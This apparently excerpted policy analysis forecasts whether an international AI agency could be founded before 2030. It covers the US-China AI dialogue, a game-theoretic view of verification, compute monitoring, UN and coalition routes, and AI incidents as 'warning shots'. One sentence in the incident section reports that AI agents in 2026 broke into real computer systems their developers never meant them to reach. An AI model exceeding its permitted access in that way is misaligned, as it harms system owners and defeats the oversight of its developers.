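The two governments didn't agree on a name for the dialogue. The American text calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as a name for the whole technology, so its scope isn't limited to systems smarter than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, Xi had accepted the term. The Chinese text still calls it the AI Dialogue. According to Mills, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative,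 saw "no specific new AI developments" in the September meeting.

Bessent was more positive on 10 November, when he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing AI models as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements a week later still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

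In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that "minimum guardrails" would be a good idea, but Trump said they "didn't get into the definition". Their most specific agreement was on military AI, where, according to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This extends a November 2024 commitment by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment includes a way to verify it, and it is hard to imagine one, because an inspector can't tell from a command centre's equipment whether an officer will really weigh the machine's advice.

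The two governments took only about six months to go from almost nothing to a continuing dialogue. In June, before the dialogue began, forecasters gave a 12 percent chance of a signed US-China treaty before 2030. That estimate should now be a little higher, although an alert channel is still far from being an agency.

The Cold War gives some idea of how long the United States and China might take to agree to inspections. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963. Less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could check from outside the other's territory with its own instruments. In 1972 they signed their first limits on missiles, which they checked largely by satellite. They did not agree to intrusive inspections of each other's missile sites until a treaty of 1987, 24 years after the hotline.

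### Why each side fears that the other will cheat

A simple game shows the difficulty. Each country either restrains its most dangerous AI work or races ahead. The numbers in each pair are illustrative and rate the result for the United States first and China second.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries do better if both hold back (3 each) than if both race (1 each). But if China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and end up with 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

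Verification can change the result. Suppose that an inspectorate catches a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other side to start racing too. A cheat then gets 4 if nobody notices and 1 if somebody does. Cheating stops paying when

4(1 − d) + 1 × d < 3, or d > 1/3

The required chance of detection depends on how much a government values winning alone. If that value is 4, a one-in-three chance is enough. If it is 10, because the government believes superintelligence would give it lasting military dominance, detection has to succeed more than seven times in nine. Inspectors therefore have to be more reliable when governments believe more strongly that AI will decide the balance of power.

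Much of the need for inspection could disappear if both governments came to believe that a race might end with nobody in control of the AI, because winning alone would then look less attractive. If winning alone is worth 2, less than the 3 for mutual restraint, neither side wants to cheat on a partner that is holding back. With these numbers, restraint becomes the better choice for each side once it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to hold back. Scher and colleagues assume a coalition that is very worried about superintelligence, where verification mostly has to reassure members that the others are holding back.

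The two governments have not reached that point yet. Bessent describes the American lead as protection, which fits the first game. Each side also has reasons to distrust the other. American officials can expect journalists and whistleblowers to expose a secret project in California more readily than one in China. Chinese officials can point out that the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying.

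### What inspectors could observe

Hardware is the easiest thing to track. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. There are nine nuclear powers, but, as he points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of the most advanced chips, and only one ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print them.

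Big data centres are also hard to hide, because they use so much electricity. Inspectors could count the chips inside to check that none had gone missing. They could also look for signs that someone was smuggling out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI.

Brundage thinks it may be quite feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but much harder to track the top hundred, let alone the top thousand. This is a serious problem because a small cluster of chips could exceed the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, who would ban any training run that takes more than 10^24 calculations (FLOP). One Nvidia B200 chip can do about 4.5 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second. At half that speed, which is realistic, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 5,100 chip-days. A thousand chips would finish in about five days, and a hundred, which fit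 into thirteen ordinary AI servers, would finish in about seven weeks.

If the world had ten million such chips and inspectors could account for 99.99 percent of them, the missing thousand would be enough to break the limit every week. A run a thousand times larger would keep 50,000 chips busy for more than three months, and no government could easily hide that. Inspectors could therefore enforce a high limit much better than the low one that the people most worried about AI want.

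Other things leave no physical trace, such as a better training method, which can exist as a few pages of notes. Brundage doubts that an inspector would notice if a company had switched off an important safety feature to speed up automated AI research. Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous research and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers, but those methods work only where people feel safe telling foreigners the truth.

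Future inspectors could find it harder to count China's advanced chips than it would be today. According to Bessent, China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. Once China can make advanced chips with its own machines, monitoring TSMC and ASML will no longer reveal how many it has. American export controls give China a strong reason to reach that point sooner, so they are slowly removing the bottleneck that inspectors would depend on.

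### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison with the IAEA works best for materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs advanced chips. Both are scarce physical goods that inspectors can count.

Thresholds are harder to set for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and new methods won't reduce that to 8 grams. But the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) includes a proposal to revise the limits as often as every couple of months, which few treaty organisations have ever managed.

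Timing may be the weakest point of verification. The Iran deal aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, so that diplomats would have time to react if it broke the rules. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or even seconds, although he says the worst activities might take months. If they take hours, even the best inspectors could report a violation too late for anyone to react, and *d* in the game falls to almost zero.

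An AI inspectorate would also differ from the IAEA in which countries it inspected. The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't building them. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including the United States and China, accept only limited, voluntary inspections. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the two strongest countries, which would make it much more like Soviet-American arms control, in which the rivals inspected each other. A forecaster who gives an AI agency good odds because the IAEA exists is relying on a precedent in which the great powers mostly agreed to have other countries inspected.

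Brundage likes the idea of an IAEA for AI but cites Iran as a warning. Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings there. Even when good inspectors settle the facts, they can't decide what to do about a country that won't follow the rules.

### Two draft agreements and their critics

Scher and colleagues wrote the most demanding draft agreement. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Members would move their AI chips into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would use export controls and sanctions to put pressure on outsiders, and would disrupt a dangerous project if nothing else worked.

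The best feature of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is that the United States and China wouldn't have to trust an international staff. Each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. Scher and colleagues also lay out a sequence of smaller steps towards the full agreement. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the agreement, because governments already take expensive precautions against far smaller dangers, such as nuclear accidents.

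The plan also faces strong objections. Its limit would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that used about four times the computing allowed. Companies would have to give up most of the business that investors have paid for. Each improvement in algorithms also makes the plan harder to carry out, because smaller clusters become dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist today. They offer the draft so that one is ready if world leaders change their minds. That is a sensible purpose, but it isn't a reason to expect an agreement before 2030.

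Scholefield and colleagues propose a less demanding, conditional treaty. Companies could continue development above a computing threshold as long as they passed audits of the model, their security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes would do the auditing and could pause any project whose risks were unacceptable. Seven such institutes or similar bodies, counting the EU's, already existed when the proposal was written, so governments would be building on organisations they already had.

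Their plan depends on tests that nobody yet knows how to do well. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe, and small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the results. Inspectors will rarely be able to stop a model if they must prove it is dangerous, but few models will pass if companies must prove they are safe. The researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review disagree about who should have to prove what. Unclear test results would be a bigger problem between rivals, because each government could accuse the other's auditors of favouring their own companies.

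Drafters also disagree on the compute threshold. The proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand, whereas missile negotiators could start from a rough idea of how many missiles each side had.

The conditional treaty is much more likely than the halt, which would clearly create a new agency. But the treaty would use a network of national institutes, so it might not create a new agency that counts for the forecast.

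### What could change either government's position before 2030

The G20 summit in Miami is days away. If Trump and Xi define their minimum guardrails there, or give the alert channel a permanent staff, the estimated chance of some joint body should rise by a few percentage points. If they issue another vague statement, the forecast should stay the same.

The trade truce expires in January 2027, and both leaders have agreed to keep it going. Because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade consultations and the Treasury secretary speaks for the American side, a new tariff war would probably stop the AI talks too. That would lower the odds of any joint organisation and make rival ones somewhat more likely.

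New chip controls also make an agency less likely, and so would evidence that China could mass-produce advanced chips on its own. Chinese production would do more damage to an inspectorate, because inspectors would lose their best source of information. It might also make Washington more willing to negotiate, since export controls would no longer be working, but the loss of information is more certain and would come sooner.

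China's Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in the autumn of 2027. Xi will probably stay in power, which would be no reason to change a forecast. An unexpected successor would make Chinese policy less predictable for a year or so, and long negotiations rarely make much progress at such times.

Forecasters are more likely to overrate the US presidential election of November 2028 than any other event. Trump can't run again, and his successor might well be friendlier to international oversight, but will take office on 20 January 2029, just over eleven months before the Metaculus deadline. At the pace of earlier treaty talks, an enthusiastic president could realistically sign up to a light organisation in 2029, but to an inspectorate only if the talks were already well advanced.

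The election could even slow progress toward an agency. During 2028, governments that expect a more cooperative president have a reason to wait, while those that expect a less cooperative one will doubt that any American promise will last. If a candidate who campaigned for an international agency wins, that should add a few percentage points to a forecast for the end of 2029. It should add clearly more to a forecast for the end of 2030, when the new administration would have been in office for almost two years.

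If Trump himself changed his mind, that would matter more than any of this, because it would leave enough time to act before 2030. He would also find it easier than most Democrats to get a treaty through the Senate, because Republican senators would be reluctant to defy him. He has given little sign of wanting one, but his position is less fixed than his speeches suggest. In September he resisted new guardrails, but by November he told an interviewer that it would be good to have a minimum of them.

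## Creating a body through the United Nations or a smaller group of states

Governments that don't want to wait for the United States and China can create an AI body through the UN or among themselves. Either route could produce one before 2030, and in several cases neither country could stop it. But without American and Chinese consent, the body would have to rely on information, shared standards and control over its members' own markets instead of inspections.

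### What the UN already has

The UN already has two AI bodies, and neither can regulate anything. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created both by resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises the evidence for governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where they discuss it.

The panel has forty experts and first met on 3 March 2026. It must publish a yearly report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, drawing on existing research. It can issue shorter briefs in between, such as one on AI agents in September 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares it with the climate panel. Governments review the climate panel's drafts and approve its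 summaries, and a full cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel is faster and more independent. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running it, but rich countries opposed any channel for political influence.

The panel's independence is good for its science but makes the panel a poor basis for a regulator. Governments are unlikely to give binding powers to experts they can't instruct, especially when four of the forty work mainly for American technology companies.

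The Dialogue, which can't adopt binding rules, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Guterres said it was the first discussion on AI of any kind for 111 of the countries (allAfrica, 2026, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*).

Oweke told Stokel-Walker that governments can review the two bodies only in 2027 or 2028, and could then give the bodies "more teeth". If the review comes in 2028, a stronger body would have to emerge from it in less than two years. The UN's record on AI so far suggests that only a body with little power could be set up that quickly. In September 2024, member states committed themselves to a panel and a dialogue, neither of which has power over anyone. They took eleven months to agree on the founding resolution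 and another six to hold the panel's first meeting, about a year and a half in total.

### What the General Assembly can create without a treaty

Any member state can propose a resolution at any time, so governments don't have to wait for the review. The UN Charter lets the General Assembly set up subsidiary organs by vote. The Assembly founded the children's fund UNICEF this way in 1946, and the UN Environment Programme in 1972, six months after a conference in Stockholm recommended it. The Environment Programme has its own staff, budget and governing body, so a similar body for AI would easily count as an international AI agency.

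No country has a veto in the General Assembly. Most resolutions need a simple majority, while budgets and other important questions need two thirds of the states voting. If all 193 members voted, two thirds would be 129, and the bloc that Oweke represented could supply that many votes on its own. The United States could still do serious damage by refusing to pay. It is assessed 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, and the Trump administration has already cut US funding to the UN.

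The bigger problem is that such an organ would have only the Assembly's limited powers. It could collect reports of incidents, publish testing methods and evaluate models that companies chose to submit, but it couldn't force a company to hand one over. Developing countries would also have the votes to shape it, and most of them have asked for training and computing power more often than for safety rules. The organ might therefore closely resemble WAICO, but within the UN.

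Governments could strengthen the organ later with a treaty, but that has been slow before. The Assembly founded the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1966. In 1979, states agreed on a treaty to make it an independent agency, and the treaty took another six years to enter into force.

The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty when negotiators can't agree. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty in Geneva, where the negotiators worked by consensus, so Australia took the text to New York and the Assembly adopted it. But India is one of the states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, and India has never signed it. A majority can adopt a treaty's text over a government's objection, but it can't bring the treaty into force if that government's ratification is required.

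### Where the veto applies

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on states without their consent. It has fifteen members, and a decision needs nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

The Security Council can create an inspectorate quickly when its five permanent members agree. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, it ordered Iraq to give up its most dangerous weapons and set up a special commission to verify that it did. The commission's first inspectors were in Iraq by June. No state had to ratify a treaty, and Iraq had little choice after its defeat.

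This is in principle the fastest route to a powerful AI agency, but the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to inspect, could each veto it. They might agree to inspections of a third country, for example one with a secret data centre. The resulting agency would be a real inspectorate, but it would oversee very little of the world's frontier AI.

The veto would also limit an agency that states had founded by treaty. If the agency reported a violation to the Council, as the IAEA does, either country could block any penalty against itself or an ally. The agency could still inspect and publish its findings, but it couldn't count on the Council to punish the countries that matter most in AI.

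### The call from Barbados

Guterres made his most specific request yet on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He asked governments to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent and credible oversight" within a year, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026).

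allAfrica reported that the proposed framework would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that the companies must also be held accountable, as companies are in aviation and medicine (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

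This falls well short of a plan for an agency. A framework can be just a document, and an existing body could do the overseeing. The timetable was also inconsistent. In Bridgetown, Guterres wanted the framework finished within a year, but the call he announced there asked states only to "begin discussions". States could easily do that by November 2027. If they also finished the discussions by then, they would have two years to set up whatever body the discussions called for.

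Reactions were friendly but mostly addressed other issues. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted small countries to be able to shut off a model they had bought. The summit's formal Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept safety principles before selling in a market. Neither the United States nor China is known to have replied to the one-year request.

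At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But raising a concern in a speech doesn't commit a government to anything, so the count is weak evidence of how many would fund an agency or obey one.

A statement from the same week in September is better evidence. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passed certain capability thresholds. The signatories represent the European Commission and twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the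 United States or China.

Verification would take the institution well beyond what the panel and the Dialogue do, and heads of government rarely sign such a request. Two of the countries, Kenya and South Africa, also signed WAICO's founding agreement, so joining the Chinese organisation hasn't stopped them from wanting another. But the request is only to "explore" an institution, which governments can do for decades, as the history of IRENA shows. Finland's minister at Bridgetown said that the summit had heeded the call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*), but no government has yet announced negotiations.

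### The next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the UN hasn't chosen his successor. The Security Council recommends a candidate and the General Assembly appoints one, so the veto applies here too. The Council held its tenth straw poll on 30 November without a result.

Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who runs the UN's trade and development body, led with eleven votes in favour and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, including one permanent member. Most diplomats are now focusing on these two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, would bring the most relevant experience to an agency modelled on his own, but eight of the fifteen members voted against him.

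Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated to lead the United Nations, wants governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons. She told the news agency AFP in September that the United States and China had to reach an agreement on AI, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian report of the interview. She also called herself a very good friend of Trump. She offered no design for an agency, and she isn't among the front-runners.

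The choice of the next Secretary-General should have little effect on the forecast. As Guterres said in 2023, only member states can create an agency. A Secretary-General can call summits, assign staff and keep a subject on the agenda. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) want the next one to build on the panel's first report. The harm from a long vacancy would be greater than the benefit of a good choice. Some diplomats expect a caretaker if the Security Council doesn't decide by the end of the year, and a caretaker would struggle to get governments to finish a framework by November.

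### Organisations that smaller groups already have

A smaller group of states can move faster than the UN because it can leave out governments that disagree. Existing groups differ mainly in how much the United States can hold them back.

The network of national AI safety and security institutes is the closest to the technical work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya but not China, launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Chesterman and Hall note that it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Each institute answers to its own government, and the network has no authority over them.

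The network's members could turn it into an organisation within months by signing a memorandum that set up a permanent secretariat and a budget. The organisation would be good at comparing tests, but it would have no right to demand a model from a company. The network's new name drops the word "safety", which suggests that some members want it to sound less like a regulator. The name change also slightly weakens the case for counting an upgraded network under the G7 question, which requires a focus on AI safety.

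The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, part of the OECD since July 2024, shares research and policy advice among more than forty countries. The OECD normally decides by consensus, so the United States could block a stronger version. But the OECD has created a much stronger body before. The United States proposed joint action on oil in December 1973, and within a year the OECD had founded the International Energy Agency, whose members were required to hold emergency oil stocks. They applied the treaty provisionally from the day they signed it, without waiting for ratification. An agency with binding rules can therefore appear in about a year when the United States leads, though few people expect it to lead on AI.

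The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, has a binding AI convention that other countries can join. The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including three from the Council's own members. Governments that join must make sure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government supervises its own companies and authorities, and a conference of the parties discusses the governments' reports. The convention exempts national security. It shows that a smaller group of states can agree on AI law, but it creates a conference of states rather than an agency.

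In 2023 the G7 adopted voluntary principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Its leaders can also create a body by announcing one. In July 1989 they set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to combat money laundering, and it published its first forty recommendations nine months later. FATF still has no treaty. Its members assess each other's laws, and foreign banks become very wary of doing business in countries on its blacklist. FATF is the best evidence that an informal club can end up regulating, although it didn't publish its first list of uncooperative countries until 2000.

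The United States chairs the G7 in 2027 and Britain chairs it in 2028, so a G7 body for AI is more likely in 2028. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a more useful forum than the G7 for a real agreement, but an agreement there would also be easier to block.

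### A forum led by Washington, or a coalition without it

Sam Altman proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in 2023, but in the *Financial Times* on 2 July 2026 he called only for a "simple framework" and a US-led forum of governments and independent technical experts. Chesterman and Hall pointed out that his article didn't mention the UN.

A US-led forum would have the best access to the companies. Washington could set it up in a few months and end it at any time. It would suit an administration that rejects international control but doesn't mind leading its allies. The forum could share warnings and perhaps agree on tests. It would become an agency only if it got a permanent staff, and a regulatory one only if the United States accepted rules for its own companies.

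Chesterman and Hall, who served on the UN's advisory body on AI, propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would begin with willing states, scientists and companies. They name Britain, France, Germany, Japan, India, South Korea, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states as possible founders. They write that the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but shouldn't be able to delay the start.

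The proposed agency would maintain evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments train regulators, but it wouldn't license every model. It would be a coordinating body with some technical authority, so it probably wouldn't count under a strict reading of the IAEA question. It might count under the G7 question, because four of the proposed founders belong to the G7.

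Political support for such a coalition grew in November. On the 9th, the leaders of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*). Two weeks later, Macron put the number of heads of state and government behind it at eighteen. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

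CeSIA is right that the text doesn't set up a body to check the promises. But France wrote the Paris Call, Germany signed the Finnish-Norwegian one, and Canada signed both. If the two efforts merged into one institution, it would have the three G7 countries that the G7 question requires.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the most developed account of how a coalition without the United States or China could affect what American and Chinese companies do. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies.

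The organisation would agree on minimum safety standards and check whether each member's laws and regulators met them. Members would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. Later, a country might have to adopt these trade restrictions to keep its certificate. A government that wanted to weaken the system would then have to persuade many others to break their own laws at the same time.

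A country gains financially from joining when the share of revenue its AI companies earn in member countries is larger than the share they would spend on meeting the standards. If a few small members account for 5 percent of revenue and the standards cost 8 percent, an outsider will give up those markets. If the EU, Japan, Britain and India join and the share rises to 30 percent, staying out costs more than meeting the standards. The incentive to join is therefore weakest at the start and grows with each large member that joins.

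Trager and colleagues accept that a small group of states may have to start the body. They also borrow from organisations that already work, including FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. National regulators would deal with the laboratories, so no foreign inspector would need to see a company's secrets, which removes one of the main American objections to an inspectorate. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is another encouraging precedent. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out and entered into force about two years after formal talks began.

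But refrigerators with the wrong gas were easy to identify and replace. AI is part of so much software and so many services that a strict import ban would shut members off from a large share of the world economy. If the United States stayed out, members would also lose the best models and could face American tariffs in response. A ban on only frontier models would be easier to enforce and would hurt members less. It would resemble Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris Call.

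At the pace of the Montreal Protocol or IRENA, formal talks would also have to open by the autumn of 2027 for an agency to exist by 2030. Trager and colleagues thought governments could agree on the structure within six months of a summit, but even then members would need a treaty or matching national laws before the certificates had any effect.

This design is still the most plausible way to create a clearly regulatory body without the consent of either great power. However, some people might not consider it similar enough to the IAEA. Trager and colleagues contrast the two because national regulators, not international staff, would deal with companies under this design.

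### One agency or a patchwork

The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 prediction of a patchwork of institutions looks accurate so far. Since late 2024, governments have launched the institutes' network, opened the Council of Europe's convention for signature, founded the UN panel and the Dialogue, and signed WAICO's agreement. No one oversees all of these efforts, and none of them includes the power to inspect laboratories.

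A Carnegie Endowment paper gives several reasons why governments would prefer a patchwork of institutions to a single AI organisation. AI raises many separate problems, from military use to access for poor countries, and one organisation would handle some of them badly. Governments can also choose different partners for each problem and make progress through declarations while a treaty isn't possible. According to the paper, a patchwork also leaves gaps and lets rivals choose whichever forum suits them or set up their own.

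None of this is a problem for the forecast in itself, because the IAEA question needs only one qualifying body. The climate patchwork that Carnegie uses as its model includes the Montreal Protocol, which has binding limits and trade restrictions, alongside weaker bodies such as the IPCC. More attempts also mean more chances. If five separate attempts each had a 5 percent chance of producing a regulator, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

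1 − (1 − 0.05)^5 ≈ 23%

They aren't independent, though. A hostile White House or a general loss of interest in AI safety would hurt most of them at once. If all five succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 5 percent, so the true figure with these inputs lies between 5 percent and the figure that assumes independence.

A patchwork can also make a regulator less likely by dividing up its work. One body writes the standards, another compares tests, a third collects incident reports, and each government enforces what it likes. These bodies do useful work, but none has enough power to act as a regulator. Governments can then tell voters that an international organisation is already dealing with the problem. The record since 2024 fits this pattern better than the hopeful one, in which a patchwork makes a regulator more likely. The patchwork argument should therefore lower the odds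 of a regulatory agency quite a lot and raise the odds of some new AI organisation.

### The routes by speed and power

The times in this table run from the start of serious talks to the body's legal founding. They are estimates based on the precedents, and they assume that the governments involved want the body. A rank of 1 means the fastest or the most powerful.

| Route | Who can block it | Time | Speed | Power |
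|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution | Any of the five permanent members | Weeks to months | 1 | 1 |
| US-led forum or upgraded network of institutes | The United States | Months | 2 | 6 |
| Coalition body without a treaty | Its own founders | About a year | 3 | 4 |
| General Assembly organ | A third of voting states, or large funders in practice | 12–18 months | 4 | 5 |
| Certification organisation | Its founders and their parliaments | 2–3 years | 5 | 3 |
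| UN treaty with inspectors | Any state whose ratification it requires | More than 3 years | 6 | 2 |

Apart from the Security Council, the faster routes mostly produce weaker bodies. The Council could create a strong body quickly only because five governments can bind all the others, and two of those five would have to vote against what they now see as their interests.

A coalition body has more power than an Assembly organ because its members choose to join and can make membership depend on following the rules. FATF did this without a treaty. The coalition route also has the most momentum, since leaders have already signed two statements and nobody outside the group can stop them. If they start in 2027, they could have an organisation by the end of 2028, in time for the G7 question. To satisfy the IAEA question as well, they would have to make the organisation's standards binding or let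 it decide who may sell frontier AI in their markets. So far, only Macron has publicly asked for anything close to that.

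## Whether an AI incident would push governments to act

Many people expect a serious AI accident to give governments the will to act that they now lack. More than 70 percent of CFR respondents thought one would make AI governance more coherent. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several leading companies broke into real computer systems that their developers had never meant them to reach. By early December, governments had responded with an alert channel, a voluntary accord and some investigations, but nobody had opened talks on an international agency.

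### From a disaster to an agency

People who work on AI risk use "warning shot" to mean a harm or near miss caused by AI that is serious enough to change what governments are willing to do. Five things have to happen before a warning shot leads to an agency, and any of them could fail to happen.

1. AI causes serious harm or comes close to it. A run of small failures may never frighten voters.
2. Governments and the public blame AI. They may blame a careless company or a human attacker instead, and after a cyberattack or a power cut it can take months to find out what happened.
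3. The harm crosses a border. A country that suffers alone can respond with its own laws.
4. A workable proposal already exists. Public attention lasts for months and drafting a treaty takes years, so governments tend to adopt something that is already on the table.
5. Leaders accept the political cost. They have to overrule their own companies and submit to foreign oversight, and they have to do it before another crisis takes over the news.

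If each of the five steps had a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five happening would be only about 17 percent (0.7^5). The 70 percent figure is illustrative, but a story can sound convincing at every step and still be unlikely as a whole.

### What forecasters expected in 2023

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tried to quantify this effect at their two-day AI Pathways workshop. Aldred (2023) reports the median forecasts in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*. About 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists took part, but on average only five or six answered each question.

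The forecasters gave an 80 percent chance of a "moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030. A disaster met their definition if it led just one head of state, cabinet member or similar official from any of the Security Council's five permanent members to express concern in public, even if nobody died. They gave a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2030.

Workshop participants put the chance that the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025 at 30 percent if a moderate catastrophe happened first and 10 percent if it didn't. Their main reason for the difference was that a shock could win support for policies that were then politically unthinkable. These forecasts were for a law in one country, which is much easier to pass than a treaty. Participants gave a 16 percent chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by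 2030 on mutual transparency about large training runs.

Another of their forecasts gives some reason for caution about the whole theory. They gave a 15 percent chance that the US government would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, months after the workshop and without any catastrophe. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a change of president mattered more in this case than any incident.

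One group at the workshop also wrote a story in which all five steps succeed. Terrorists use an advanced model to blackmail politicians in several countries, Interpol uncovers the plot, and the media coverage pushes governments towards a pause. The United States then leads the world towards a treaty that bans the largest training runs. China resists at first but complies because its access to AI chips depends on doing so. The story assumes that the US government is willing to act and that China is at least five years behind, and neither assumption fits 2026.

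### How likely a major disaster is, and how soon

A newer and larger survey uses a stricter definition of disaster. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and 35 percent among members of the public.

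According to the institute's summary, experts and superforecasters both think that *if* a major event occurs, there is a 50 percent chance it will happen by 2035. The next sentence gives a 25 percent chance by 2031 but doesn't repeat the "if", so read alone, it would mean a 25 percent chance of a major disaster by 2031.

That reading fits badly with the other figures. The experts' forecasts imply about a 31 percent chance of an event by 2035 (half of 62 percent). If 25 points of that fell before the end of 2031, only 6 would be left for the following four years, when AI will presumably be more powerful and more widely used. The one-in-four figure almost certainly has the same condition as the sentence before it, so it has to be multiplied by the chance that an event happens.

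| Major AI-driven harm event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| By 2035 (half of the above) | 31% | 35% |
| By 2031 (a quarter of the above) | 15.5% | 17.5% |

The last two rows are approximate, because the product of two medians isn't exactly the median of each respondent's product. They imply a risk of roughly 3 percent a year from the survey to the end of 2031. For a disaster to produce an agency before 2030, it would probably have to happen by the end of 2028, which would leave a year to found a lightweight agency. The chance of a major event by then is only about 6 or 7 percent.

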